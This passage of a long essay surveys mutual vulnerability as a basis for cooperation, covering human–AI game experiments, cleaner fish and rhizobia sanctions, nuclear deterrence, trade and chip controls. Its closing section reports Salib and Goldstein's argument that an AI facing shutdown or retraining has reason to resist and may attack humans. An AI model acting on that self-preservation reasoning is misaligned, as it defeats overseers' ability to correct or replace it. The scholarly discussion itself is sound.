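How people treat machines also depends on where they live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). In Japan, 56 percent of second players in the trust game cooperated with an AI and 66 percent with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with AIs and with people at nearly identical rates.

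The sample might have been too small to detect a modest difference in Japan. But Japanese second players were clearly more likely to cooperate with AI than American ones, only 34 percent of whom did.

Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported more guilt than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may exploit machines because they don't regard them as things that can be "hurt", and they cite a finding that more people in Japan than in the United States believe robots can have emotions. If that is the explanation, people's belief that a machine is vulnerable protects it, and that belief may have little to do with whether the machine is vulnerable. But the experiment didn't measure this belief, and the two countries differ in many other ways.

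### A machine among people

A machine may also be safer in a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) formed groups of three people and one program. They told some groups that the fourth member was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four.

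The label made no detectable difference. With 236 participants, Mutzner and colleagues could rule out an effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Players mostly responded to how much the group had contributed in the previous round.

Mutzner and colleagues think the label had no effect because players saw only the group's total and couldn't tell who had given what. Another possible reason is that a player who contributed less to take advantage of the AI would also have taken money from two other people. If so, the presence of those people protected the AI, much as the able workers protected the disabled one in Sugden's game.

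### When the machine can retaliate

In a repeated game, an AI can make a person worse off by ceasing to cooperate. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, a language model made by OpenAI. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and after each round there was an 80 percent chance of another. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection is enough to deter a self-interested player from defecting if the discount factor δ is at least 0.35. Here δ was 0.8, so such a player had ample reason to cooperate with a partner who would retaliate.

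Without communication, people cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. After one chat with the AI before the first round, they cooperated in 84 percent. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point.

The AI could retaliate in all of these versions, and it behaved much the same in each. It opened with cooperation in at least about nine out of ten games and rarely defected first. The difference was presumably in what people expected of it. Exposure to retaliation did not make people cooperate reliably until they had talked to the other player, much as talking helps in a stag hunt.

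Anwar and Georgalos ran the version without chat at a laboratory in Birmingham and the two versions with chat in Lancaster, because they had run out of participants there. They don't expect the difference in location to matter, since both groups were students at large British universities who followed the same procedure. The effect is large, but differences between the two groups could explain some of it.

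Anwar and Georgalos also had pairs of people play each other, with a chat before every round. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. Karpus and colleagues found the reverse among Americans in games played once. The two designs differ in several ways, including chat, so the AI's ability to retaliate is only one possible reason for the different results.

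Against another person, players most often used tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. With the AI, they most often cooperated no matter what it did. But cooperation with the AI broke down so rarely that it is hard to tell whether these players would have retaliated if it had defected. When a partner defected, people who had threatened to punish defection did so only about half the time. The AI punished defections for longer than people did.

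## Partnerships between species

The people in these experiments knew the rules and could think about what a partner might do next. Plants and bacteria can't think, yet many of them live in lasting partnerships with very different species. Biologists call a partnership that benefits both species a mutualism. They call an organism that takes the benefits without giving anything back a cheat, though the term doesn't imply intent.

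In such partnerships, natural selection can have the same effect as deterrence, although no organism foresees a punishment. Suppose half of the bacteria in a field supply nitrogen to plants and the other half cheat by supplying none, and the plants treat the cheats so badly that the cheats leave half as many descendants as the others. No individual bacterium has to change its behavior, but the others will outbreed the cheats, and after ten generations fewer than one bacterium in a thousand will be a cheat.

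The plants don't need foresight either. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that a plant can benefit from favoring its more helpful partners. When it does, plants that favor them leave more offspring. This avoids a problem faced by nuclear strategists, who had to explain why a country already in ruins would retaliate.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

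The cleaner wrasse, a small fish that lives on coral reefs, eats parasites off other fish, called clients. One cleaner may have more than 2,000 of these encounters a day, according to Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*. But cleaners prefer to eat the client's mucus, which biologists count as cheating because the client needs it. A bitten client usually jolts briefly, and researchers can count the jolts from a few meters away.

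Cleaners hardly ever cheat the roughly 15 percent of client species that hunt fish of the cleaner's size. On an Egyptian reef, the median predatory species jolted (a sign of being cheated) 0 times per 100 seconds of cleaning, while clients in general averaged about 5. It made no difference whether the predator could reach other cleaners, which suggests that its ability to eat the cleaner mattered more than its ability to leave. A cleaner that gets eaten can't learn from its mistake, so this caution must come from natural selection or from milder experiences with other clients.

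Predators and their cleaners are both vulnerable, but the cleaner is much more so, because it risks being killed and the predator risks only losing a cleaner. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that predators hold back because a cleaner's repeated visits are worth more to them than one small meal. This reasoning follows the logic of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bshary and Noë note that nobody had tested his proposal, and that predators may sometimes eat cleaners.

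Predatory fish might also differ from other clients in ways unrelated to danger, such as the taste of their mucus. Another experiment gives better evidence that cleaners respond to what a client can do. Researchers put an anesthetized surgeonfish without parasites into a cleaner's tank, and most cleaners scraped the helpless fish instead of eating the available prawns.

Harmless clients have two ways to discourage cleaners from cheating. Clients that live near a single cleaner often chase it when it bites them. At the same client's next visit after a chase, the median number of jolts, a sign of bites, was 0. Clients that roam more widely can switch cleaners. Long-nosed parrotfish returned to the same cleaner 65 percent of the time after a visit without conflict, but switched to another about 90 percent of the time after a bite. Bshary and Noë consider the two methods about equally effective.

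Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested both methods with plastic plates in place of clients. Each plate held prawn, which all 24 cleaners preferred, and a mixture containing fish flakes. For eight cleaners, eating prawn made the plate chase them around the tank. For another eight, it made the plate leave. The last eight could eat what they liked. After six training sessions, the first two groups ate significantly less prawn than before, even though the plate no longer responded. The third group ate only prawn until it ran out.

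Grazing fish that chase cleaners gain nothing by exploiting them, because grazers don't eat fish. As in Raub's trust game, only one side, here the cleaner, is tempted to cheat, so only that side needs to face a loss for cheating. *From parasitism to mutualism* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2002) shows in a model that cooperation can last even when only one side can cheat, provided the possible victim has enough control over the length of the encounter. When victims have less control, the relationship becomes more like parasitism.

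Some clients that visit in large schools seem to be in that position. They jolt about 20 times per 100 seconds, compared with about 5 when the same species visits alone. Bshary and Noë suggest that a fish in a school stays as long as the school does, even if the cleaner keeps biting it.

Clients may also advertise their ability to punish cleaners. When researchers moved cleaners to a new part of the reef, clients with no other cleaner nearby chased the newcomers without provocation in about a quarter of encounters. Clients that had access to other cleaners treated the newcomers normally.

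Other cleaners don't follow the same pattern, so a client's ability to eat its cleaner evidently doesn't guarantee good treatment. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp* covers 1,028 cleanings, including 371 of predatory fish. Clients jolted or flinched in about 40 percent of them, but none attacked a shrimp. One group of shrimp made a predatory lizardfish jolt 56 times in a single visit.

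Even cleaner wrasse don't always cooperate with their clients, the fish they clean. *To clean or not to clean* reports that wrasse in a tidal habitat frequently bit their clients and also pecked at coral for food. Having other food may explain the biting, since a cleaner then loses less when a client leaves, but the habitat may also differ from an ordinary reef in other ways that affect how cleaners behave.

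### Plants that starve unhelpful bacteria

Peas, soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small swellings on their roots called nodules. The plant feeds the bacteria, and they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. This takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use for their own growth. Several strains usually live on the same plant, so a strain that supplies no nitrogen can still benefit from a plant that the others keep healthy.

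In 2003, three of the biologists who built the sanctions model and a colleague tested this on soybeans. They forced normally helpful bacteria to cheat by replacing the nitrogen around the roots with argon, which cut their nitrogen production to an estimated 1 percent of normal. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules. In the last two cases, the same plant had both productive and unproductive nodules, so it could treat them differently.

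The unproductive bacteria did worse in all three experiments. Their reproductive success fell by about half, and the remaining bacteria survived less well in sand over the next five months. Soybeans seem to impose this sanction by restricting oxygen to an unproductive nodule, since the oxygen level inside fell within 48 hours. The bacteria probably weren't short of nitrogen themselves, since the researchers calculated that even 1 percent of normal nitrogen production would have let them quadruple in number during the ten-day experiment on single nodules.

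If sanctions halve a strain's reproduction, cheating benefits the strain only if the energy saved would otherwise more than double its reproduction. The experiment doesn't show how much energy a natural cheat would save. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* raises this problem about another soybean experiment, which altered the nitrogen around individual nodules. Bacteria that can't fix nitrogen because none is available may not get the same advantage as bacteria that don't put energy into fixing it.

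Sanctions can restrain the bacteria even if only the bacteria are vulnerable. But the plant's need for nitrogen also protects productive bacteria, because the plant benefits from feeding them. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, researchers gave a relative of alfalfa so much nitrogen fertilizer that it no longer needed its bacteria. Although these bacteria were a normal, productive strain, the plant's nodules showed signs of sanctions, as did those on plants whose bacteria produced no nitrogen. A partner that no longer needs the other may therefore treat it much like a cheater, even if it is able to cooperate.

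Sanctions can also be less precise than the soybean experiment suggests. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, compared a productive strain, a strain that produced about 30 percent as much nitrogen, and one that produced none. Peas sanctioned the intermediate strain when the productive strain was also present, but not when the only alternative was the one that produced none. How a plant treats a strain therefore depends on which other strains are available.

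When two strains shared a nodule, peas sanctioned the whole nodule, so the productive strain suffered along with the useless one. This stops unproductive bacteria from escaping sanctions by sharing a nodule with better ones, but it also weakens the reward for being productive, just as false alarms weaken deterrence between states. Even in a sanctioned nodule, the number of bacteria able to reproduce had not fallen after four weeks. These bacteria were smaller, which Underwood and colleagues interpret as a sign of starvation, and an earlier study found that their numbers collapsed by eight weeks.

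Other recent work has found only weak preferences for good partners. In *Alfalfa varieties can weakly choose beneficial nitrogen-fixing bacteria*, Guha, Gil Polo and colleagues (2026) gave three varieties of alfalfa a mixture of 117 strains. The more helpful strains did slightly better on two of the varieties, but no variety grew as well with the mixture as with its best single strain. Guha and colleagues write that "a few legumes" can favor good strains, a much weaker claim than that legumes in general do so.

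Plants of the same species can also differ in how well they reward helpful bacteria. Burghardt, Sydow and colleagues compared two lines of an alfalfa relative in *Genetic variation in host selectivity and adaptive strain enrichment in legume-rhizobia symbiosis* (2026). In both lines, large nodules had a larger share of helpful strains. One line had more scope to reward these strains because its nodules grew larger and varied more in size, but it was worse at doing so. Bacteria can evolve too, and there is evidence that some rhizobia living with the wild legume *Acmispon strigosus* can get around the plant's defenses and exploit it.

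Some partnerships may last without sanctions because neither side would gain by cheating. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* simulates plants that trade with fungi on their roots. In many of the simulations, no change in what the partners exchanged would have helped one and harmed the other. Models in which every contribution harms the giver exclude this possibility by assumption, and so exaggerate the need for punishment.

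Punishment seems to be uncommon among social animals too. According to *Social interdependencies*, an animal most often responds to unfair treatment by shunning its partner and finding another. Punishment works where it occurs, but it may require one partner to be more powerful than the other.

### When harm to the partner is harm to oneself

Cheating would be less of a problem for legumes if each plant had only one strain of bacteria and passed it on to its seeds. A strain that harmed the plant would then leave fewer descendants. The strain and the plant would share a fate, so neither would need to punish the other.

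How well a shared fate protects the host depends on how the symbiont, the organism living in or on it, reaches new hosts. Suppose a gentle alga living in a jellyfish reaches 10 new hosts. A greedier alga leaves its host with 40 percent fewer offspring but releases twice as many cells into the water. If algae pass only from a jellyfish to its offspring, the greedy one reaches 6 new hosts. If they spread only through the water, it reaches 20. If they spread both ways, the greedy alga reaches more hosts than the gentle one when more than about 29 percent of the gentle alga's new hosts come through the water. A partly shared fate may therefore not be enough to protect the host.

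Some viruses can live in a bacterium without killing it. The virus f1, described in *Virus wars*, slows its host's growth and passes to both daughter cells when the host divides. In 1991, Bull, Molineux and Rice reported an experiment in which they controlled how bacterial viruses spread. Viruses that could spread only from parent to daughter cells evolved to do less harm and lost the ability to infect new hosts.

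*A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum* (Sachs and Wilcox, 2005) describes an experiment with jellyfish and the algae that live inside them. In one group the algae passed from parent to offspring, and in the other they spread between jellyfish by infection. The infectious algae evolved to multiply faster and leave their hosts in larger numbers, and the jellyfish carrying them grew less and had fewer offspring.

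In nature, most of these algae reach their hosts through seawater. Sachs and Wilcox found a trade-off between harming the host and the algae's own success, and they think such trade-offs may help keep infectious partners beneficial, even though this way of spreading might be expected to make them all parasites. An alga that badly weakens its host may lose that host before spreading very far.

Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, found that bacteria that live inside amoebas also became more infectious and more harmful when they had to reach new hosts to survive. But *Mutualism in disguise* describes a mosquito parasite that spreads by both routes and has traits that help the mosquito produce eggs.

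One experiment with M13, another virus that infects bacteria, doesn't fit this pattern. Viruses with few or moderate opportunities to infect new hosts did more harm than those that spread only by infection. A referee in PeerJ's *Review History* called this the most interesting finding and suggested several explanations, including that the virus populations may have differed in size, or that viruses passed from parent to daughter may have been more helpful to the particular bacteria they had evolved with.

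Unlike deterrence, shared fate can protect a host that can't retaliate and doesn't even detect the harm. The symbiont must be vulnerable to what happens to the host, but the host doesn't need to depend on the symbiont. The symbiont also doesn't need to care about its host, whereas Yoshida and Man had to make one simulated agent's hunger count in another's reward.

But an organism that can easily replace its partner doesn't share that partner's fate. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* models this problem. When agents can choose new partners, they usually cooperate more while others are watching, since a good reputation attracts partners, but they help less when nobody is watching, because they have less to lose if their current partner comes to harm. Being able to leave protects a parrotfish from a cleaner that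 bites, but it can also make it easier to abandon a partner in trouble.

### Partners that can plan

Selection and trial-and-error learning both depend on repetition. Bshary and Grutter think cleaners learned so quickly in the laboratory because wild cleaners have so many encounters to learn from. A plant's sanctions can change which bacteria are common, but only after many bacteria have lived and died.

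An agent that plans could be easier to restrain than a bacterium, since the threat of a punishment it has never experienced may be enough. But in the bacterium's position, such an agent could also supply nitrogen only while the plant was able to cut off its oxygen, and stop once it had found another source of oxygen. Rhizobia may evolve ways around a plant's defenses, but an individual bacterium can't plan to stop cooperating when it gets the chance.

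A soybean also doesn't punish a nodule just because it expects the bacteria to become unproductive next month. Agents that plan can attack over a danger that doesn't exist yet, as declining countries do in Powell's model. These partnerships therefore provide little evidence about preventive war or other commitment problems.

Shared fate may carry over better, because it doesn't depend on catching a cheat. An agent that couldn't survive without its partner would have a reason to protect that partner, even if the agent could plan years ahead. However, an agent that plans ahead could also work to end its dependence, and its partner might not notice until it had succeeded.

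## Nuclear weapons and trade between states

States provide the longest record of deliberate mutual vulnerability, through both trade and nuclear weapons. Governments plan ahead, and some have knowingly left a rival able to ruin them. States are all one kind of agent, since each has land, people and wealth to lose, but they have had far more at stake than students in experiments with on-screen rockets.

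### Counting wars between nuclear-armed states

Political scientists test whether nuclear weapons prevent war by comparing pairs of states. They treat each pair in each year as one observation and try to allow for other influences, such as distance and alliances. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one had them.

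According to Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. That estimate is implausibly large, and Bell and Miller (2013), who repeated the earlier analysis, blame a computational error for inflating the effect several million times. Using different methods, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without nuclear weapons.

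They also point out that most nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight each other. Many are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive. During the Cold War, memories of the Second World War may also have discouraged fighting.

But with so few cases, a result that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence against deterrence. In data for 1954 to 2010, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, count 44 nuclear-armed pairs with 1,115 yearly observations, compared with more than 513,000 observations for pairs without nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons made no difference and all pairs fought one war in every 5,000 observations, the expected number of wars among the nuclear-armed pairs would be about 0.2, and there would be an 80 percent chance of seeing none. A single war would make these pairs look unusually warlike, and India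 and Pakistan fought one in 1999.

Bailo and Goldsmith object to both studies because they compare nuclear-armed pairs of states with all other pairs. Botswana and Costa Rica count as a pair without nuclear weapons, but the peace between them is weak evidence of how India and Pakistan would behave without nuclear weapons. Peace between France and Britain is equally weak evidence of deterrence, since they are allies.

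### Smaller wars between nuclear powers

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability–instability paradox. If neither side would dare to start a nuclear war, each may feel safe enough to fight a small conventional one. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Secure second-strike forces might therefore prevent the worst war while making smaller ones more likely.

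Powell suggested in 2015 that a weaker but more determined state can start a limited fight because the danger of escalation stops its stronger opponent from using its full strength. This differs from Snyder's explanation, in which small wars happen because escalation is unlikely. A high number of small wars would fit either explanation.

Bell and Miller found little evidence of the paradox after accounting for how often each pair of states had fought before both had nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith tried to solve the comparison problem by studying three pairs of rivals separately. For each, they combined other pairs into an artificial pair with a similar history of conflict, then used it to estimate what would have happened if the second state had not acquired nuclear weapons.

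| Pair | Both had nuclear weapons from | Conflict afterward, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China and India | 1988 | About the same |
| United States and North Korea | 2006 | Lower |

Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox, and Bailo and Goldsmith warn that researchers study this pair so often partly because it fits. Even for this pair, the comparison is shaky because Egypt and Israel make up 57 percent of the artificial pair, and their 1979 peace treaty may explain some of the gap. The North Korean result is based on only four years of data.

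These studies may also miss proxy wars between nuclear powers. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found significantly more of it between nuclear-armed states. If they are right, some of the violence falls on people in third countries, who can do little to threaten either nuclear power.

### Kargil and the four days in May

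India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers met in Lahore and seemed close to a lasting improvement in relations. A few months later, India discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. More than a thousand people died as India fought to recover the positions, though it didn't send its army across the line.

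Scholars disagree about how nuclear weapons affected each side. India's army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, said that India stayed on its side mainly to win international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly thinks it did so mainly because it feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle this.

In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, argues that Pakistan's military sees nuclear weapons as a way to weaken India and keep it off balance. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes that the weapons encouraged the Kargil operation, although the operation began only a year after Pakistan's nuclear tests.

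The most serious fighting since then began after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025. India accused Pakistan of organizing the attack, which Pakistan denied. The two countries fought from May 7 to 10, in a conflict that *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) calls an 88-hour war. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the fighting went beyond earlier crises in its geographic reach, weapons and damage. It ended after diplomacy led mainly by the United States.

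India and Pakistan both seem to have expected to avoid nuclear war. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* takes this belief as a sign that the paradox still applies. Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* finds that neither country has used these crises to signal a real plan to use nuclear weapons. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes past de-escalation to a shared fear of nuclear war and to each side's confidence that the other won't force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation.

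India and Pakistan fought three wars between 1947 and 1971. Since their nuclear tests in 1998, they have had five crises and one other conflict, which killed more than a thousand people. Nuclear weapons may well have prevented another full-scale war, as Sood believes, but they haven't prevented repeated violence. Sood also describes a possible trend in which India responded to terrorist attacks with increasing force in 2016, 2019 and 2025, and Pakistan answered more forcefully in the last two cases. If each crisis that ends safely makes both sides more confident about the next, they may eventually enter one they can't control.

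India's relations with China have been calmer than those with Pakistan. Both India and China say they won't use nuclear weapons first, and neither regards their border dispute as a matter of survival. Pakistan has much the same weapons as India but relies on them to make up for weaker conventional forces, so it threatens to use them against a conventional attack too.

### Wars that escalate by accident

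A government facing an enemy that can retaliate would rarely choose to start a nuclear war, but a conventional war could become nuclear through a misread map, a false alarm or an attack on the wrong command center. Schram (2025) models this danger in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*. A defender first decides how large a conventional army to build. A challenger then decides whether to try seizing something the defender holds. If it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give it up.

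Let p be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. The war ends conventionally at the rate α/[p(1 − p)], where α is a positive constant, so an even contest lasts longest. It becomes nuclear by accident at the rate n. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is therefore

n / (n + α/[p(1 − p)])

If α is 0.25 and n is 0.05, an evenly matched war has a 4.8 percent chance of becoming nuclear. If the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning, the war is shorter and the risk is 1.8 percent.

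To deter the challenger, the defender must be strong enough to make a challenge unattractive and strong enough to be willing to fight. Let v be the value of what is in dispute, c the cost of conventional fighting per unit of time, and N the loss from nuclear war. If these are the same for both sides, the defender needs a chance of winning at least as large as both

αv/(c + nN) and 1 − αv/(c + nN)

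The danger of nuclear war lowers the first number because the challenger has more to lose, and raises the second because the defender also has more to lose. The table uses α = 0.25, c = 3 and N = 100.

| Value of what is in dispute | Chance of winning needed without nuclear risk (n = 0) | Chance needed with nuclear risk (n = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 63% |
| 4 | 67% | 75% |

When both sides care a great deal about what is at stake, as they did about West Germany, the danger helps the defender. When the stakes are lower, the danger makes the defender more reluctant to fight, so the defender needs a larger army to make its promise to fight believable. Schram thinks this helps explain why the United States still needed expensive conventional forces despite having nuclear weapons.

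War becomes less likely in the model as n rises, but partly because defenders give things up without a fight. Wars also tend to be shorter. A state may try to keep a conflict short by using less force or by using overwhelming force. Schram suggests the second approach partly explains the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when 30,000 troops surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolution in about a week. When the Soviet leader Khrushchev was asked by his son why the Americans hadn't intervened, Khrushchev answered that perhaps they hadn't had time.

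Schram acknowledges that a government has many reasons to end a revolution quickly. Schram also assumes in the model that danger accumulates over time. If the opening attack is the most dangerous moment, using more force to shorten a war could make escalation more likely.

### What decades without nuclear war can prove

Dangerous accidents can also happen in peacetime. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, nobody was hurt, and Pakistan didn't retaliate.

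One can read such cases as evidence that people catch mistakes or that they have been lucky. The absence of nuclear war doesn't settle the matter. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war were constant and independent from year to year, the chance of getting through that period safely would be:

| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of 77 years without one |
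|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 4% | 4% |

Given the record, a 4 percent annual risk of nuclear war looks unlikely, but the record is weak evidence for choosing between 0.1 percent and 1 percent. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 63 percent.

Even if nuclear weapons make war rarer, they could do more harm than good. *Article Review 138* (Phillips, 2020) discusses the political scientist Andrew Kydd's proposal to multiply the likelihood of war by the harm it would do. Suppose a conventional world war would kill 50 million people and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is one million lives a year. If nuclear weapons cut the chance to 0.2 percent but raise the death toll to two billion, the expected loss rises to four million lives a year.

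When players choose whether to escalate in a game of chicken, Kydd finds, a more destructive war lowers the expected loss. The Hawk–Dove game gave the same result, with an expected damage of V²/C, where V was the value of the prize and C the cost of a fight. But Kydd also considers a floor below which the likelihood of war cannot fall. If an accident causes a fight in a fraction f of encounters, however careful the players are, the expected damage is roughly

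V²/C + fC

With V = 2 and f = 0.001, the total damage is 0.22 when C is 20 and falls to about 0.13 when C is 63. Beyond that, the damage from accidents grows faster than the damage from deliberate fights shrinks, and the total reaches about 2 when C is 2,000. More exposure therefore reduces the total only up to a point, which depends on how often accidents happen.

### Trade as a reason not to fight

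Losing trade harms a state less than nuclear war would, but that loss is much easier to impose. *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2011; first printed in 1999) reports less conflict between states that depend on each other economically, based on data from 1885 to 1992. It reports similar effects for democracy and membership in international organizations.

Oneal and Russett measured trade between two states as a share of each one's national income and used the smaller share. The less dependent state has less to lose, so its dependence better indicates whether trade will restrain both. This matches the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player needs enough exposure to meet its own threshold for cooperating.

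The political scientist Katherine Barbieri reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1996. In data from 1870 to 1938, she found that extensive economic ties made military disputes more likely. One reason for the disagreement is that she measured dependence by a partner's share of a country's total trade. Suppose a country with a national income of 100 has total trade of 4, of which 3 is with one neighbor. Trade with the neighbor is 75 percent of the country's total trade but equals only 3 percent of its income, so the country is highly dependent by Barbieri's measure but not by one based on income.

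Cause and effect are also hard to separate. States trade more with partners they expect to stay at peace with, so peace may explain the trade. Neighbors trade a lot and also have borders to quarrel over, which could make trade look more dangerous than it is.

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke attributes peace between states more to open financial markets, economic development and similar foreign-policy interests than to trade in goods. He also argues that a leader who threatens war may frighten investors away and harm the economy, even if war never comes. Other governments can take the threat more seriously because the leader risked that harm to make it. This reduces the uncertainty about resolve that Fearon thought could lead to war.

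### What 1914 says about trade

Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners when they went to war in 1914, so trade evidently didn't give them enough reason to stay at peace. But the crisis began with Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, and Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu have argued that economic ties were weaker among those states. Commitments to other states then drew Britain and Germany in.

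Dale Copeland thinks researchers should have looked at the trade states expect to have, rather than the trade they have now. In his theory, a dependent state compares war with its expected trade, and may attack if it thinks that trade will soon end. Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to a state whose discount factor δ is 0.9. If it expects the trade to continue forever, peace is worth 100. If it expects trade only this year and next, peace is worth 19. The state would prefer a war worth 40 only in the second case, although its current trade is the same in both.

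Copeland argues that German leaders before 1914 feared losing access to markets and raw materials. Japan in 1941 is a clearer example. It depended on American oil, and when the United States cut off the supply, Japan's leaders had to choose between giving up their conquests in China and seizing oil elsewhere before their reserves ran out. The embargo made Japan's dependence a reason to act quickly rather than a reason to keep the peace. As in Powell's model of power shifts, the incentive to fight came from an expected loss that the other side couldn't credibly promise to prevent.

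### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China each control something the other needs. The United States limits China's access to advanced computer chips, while China dominates the supply of many minerals used in electronics and weapons. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

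In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and some other minerals to the United States in retaliation for new US chip restrictions. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China then imposed controls on certain rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, in April 2025 and greatly widened them in October. The controls helped push the United States to back down in that year's trade war. The two governments agreed to a truce in South Korea, and China suspended the mineral ban and the October expansion of the rare-earth controls.

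The truce hasn't stopped smaller trade restrictions. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026, China put ten American companies on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement. In November, the United States introduced new rules to limit Chinese access to advanced chips. China said the rules violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures, but on November 24 it extended the suspension of its mineral ban. The pause on the additional rare-earth controls now runs until January 10, 2027.

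China's restraint also puts pressure on Washington. China could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire, and a researcher at its Commerce Ministry told reporters that the country still had "many options". By extending the suspension only briefly, China keeps the supply flowing while reminding Washington that it could cut it off. Mutual dependence may have helped preserve the truce, but The Straits Times also mentions Xi Jinping's wish for calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027 and his confidence in his relationship with Donald Trump.

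Using dependence as leverage also gives the target a reason to become less dependent. The United States has been paying to develop its own rare-earth supply, and China has been trying to make better chips at home. Each side may become harder to coerce and have less to lose if trade stops. In Copeland's theory, the danger comes before then, if one side still needs the other's goods but no longer expects to be able to buy them.

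### Threatening a rival's AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states could deter each other from racing to dominate the world with AI. A state that tried this would expect its rivals to sabotage its project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

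Critics object that a government may be unable to tell when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack. A nuclear strike is obvious, and a country with a second-strike capability can wait for it before retaliating. But sabotage has to come before the rival gains a decisive advantage, so a government that waits for certainty may wait too long. That government is in a similar position to Powell's declining country, except that it also has to guess how fast the other side is rising. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its most advanced work, which would make the guess harder.

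## Humans and AI systems as possible opponents

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what happens when a conflict is between humans and an AI system, rather than between states. The system they consider has goals that conflict with people's and can plan around what others will do. It is also moderately powerful, meaning that people can't reliably control it but it would run some risk by fighting them. It doesn't have to feel anything, so the argument doesn't depend on artificial empathy.

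The law currently treats an AI system as its owner's property. If an AI shares 40 percent of its company's goals, the company has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can't pursue its goals once somebody has shut it down or retrained it, so it has reason to resist. If it does, the government will probably take the company's side. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back.

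Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AI as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals. A limited attack would leave the victim able to retaliate, so an attacker tries to disable the other side permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
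| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

These are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier examples, multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack and each get 1,000 instead of 3,000. The numbers are only illustrative, and are based on the assumptions that an attacker can seize resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than being caught unprepared.

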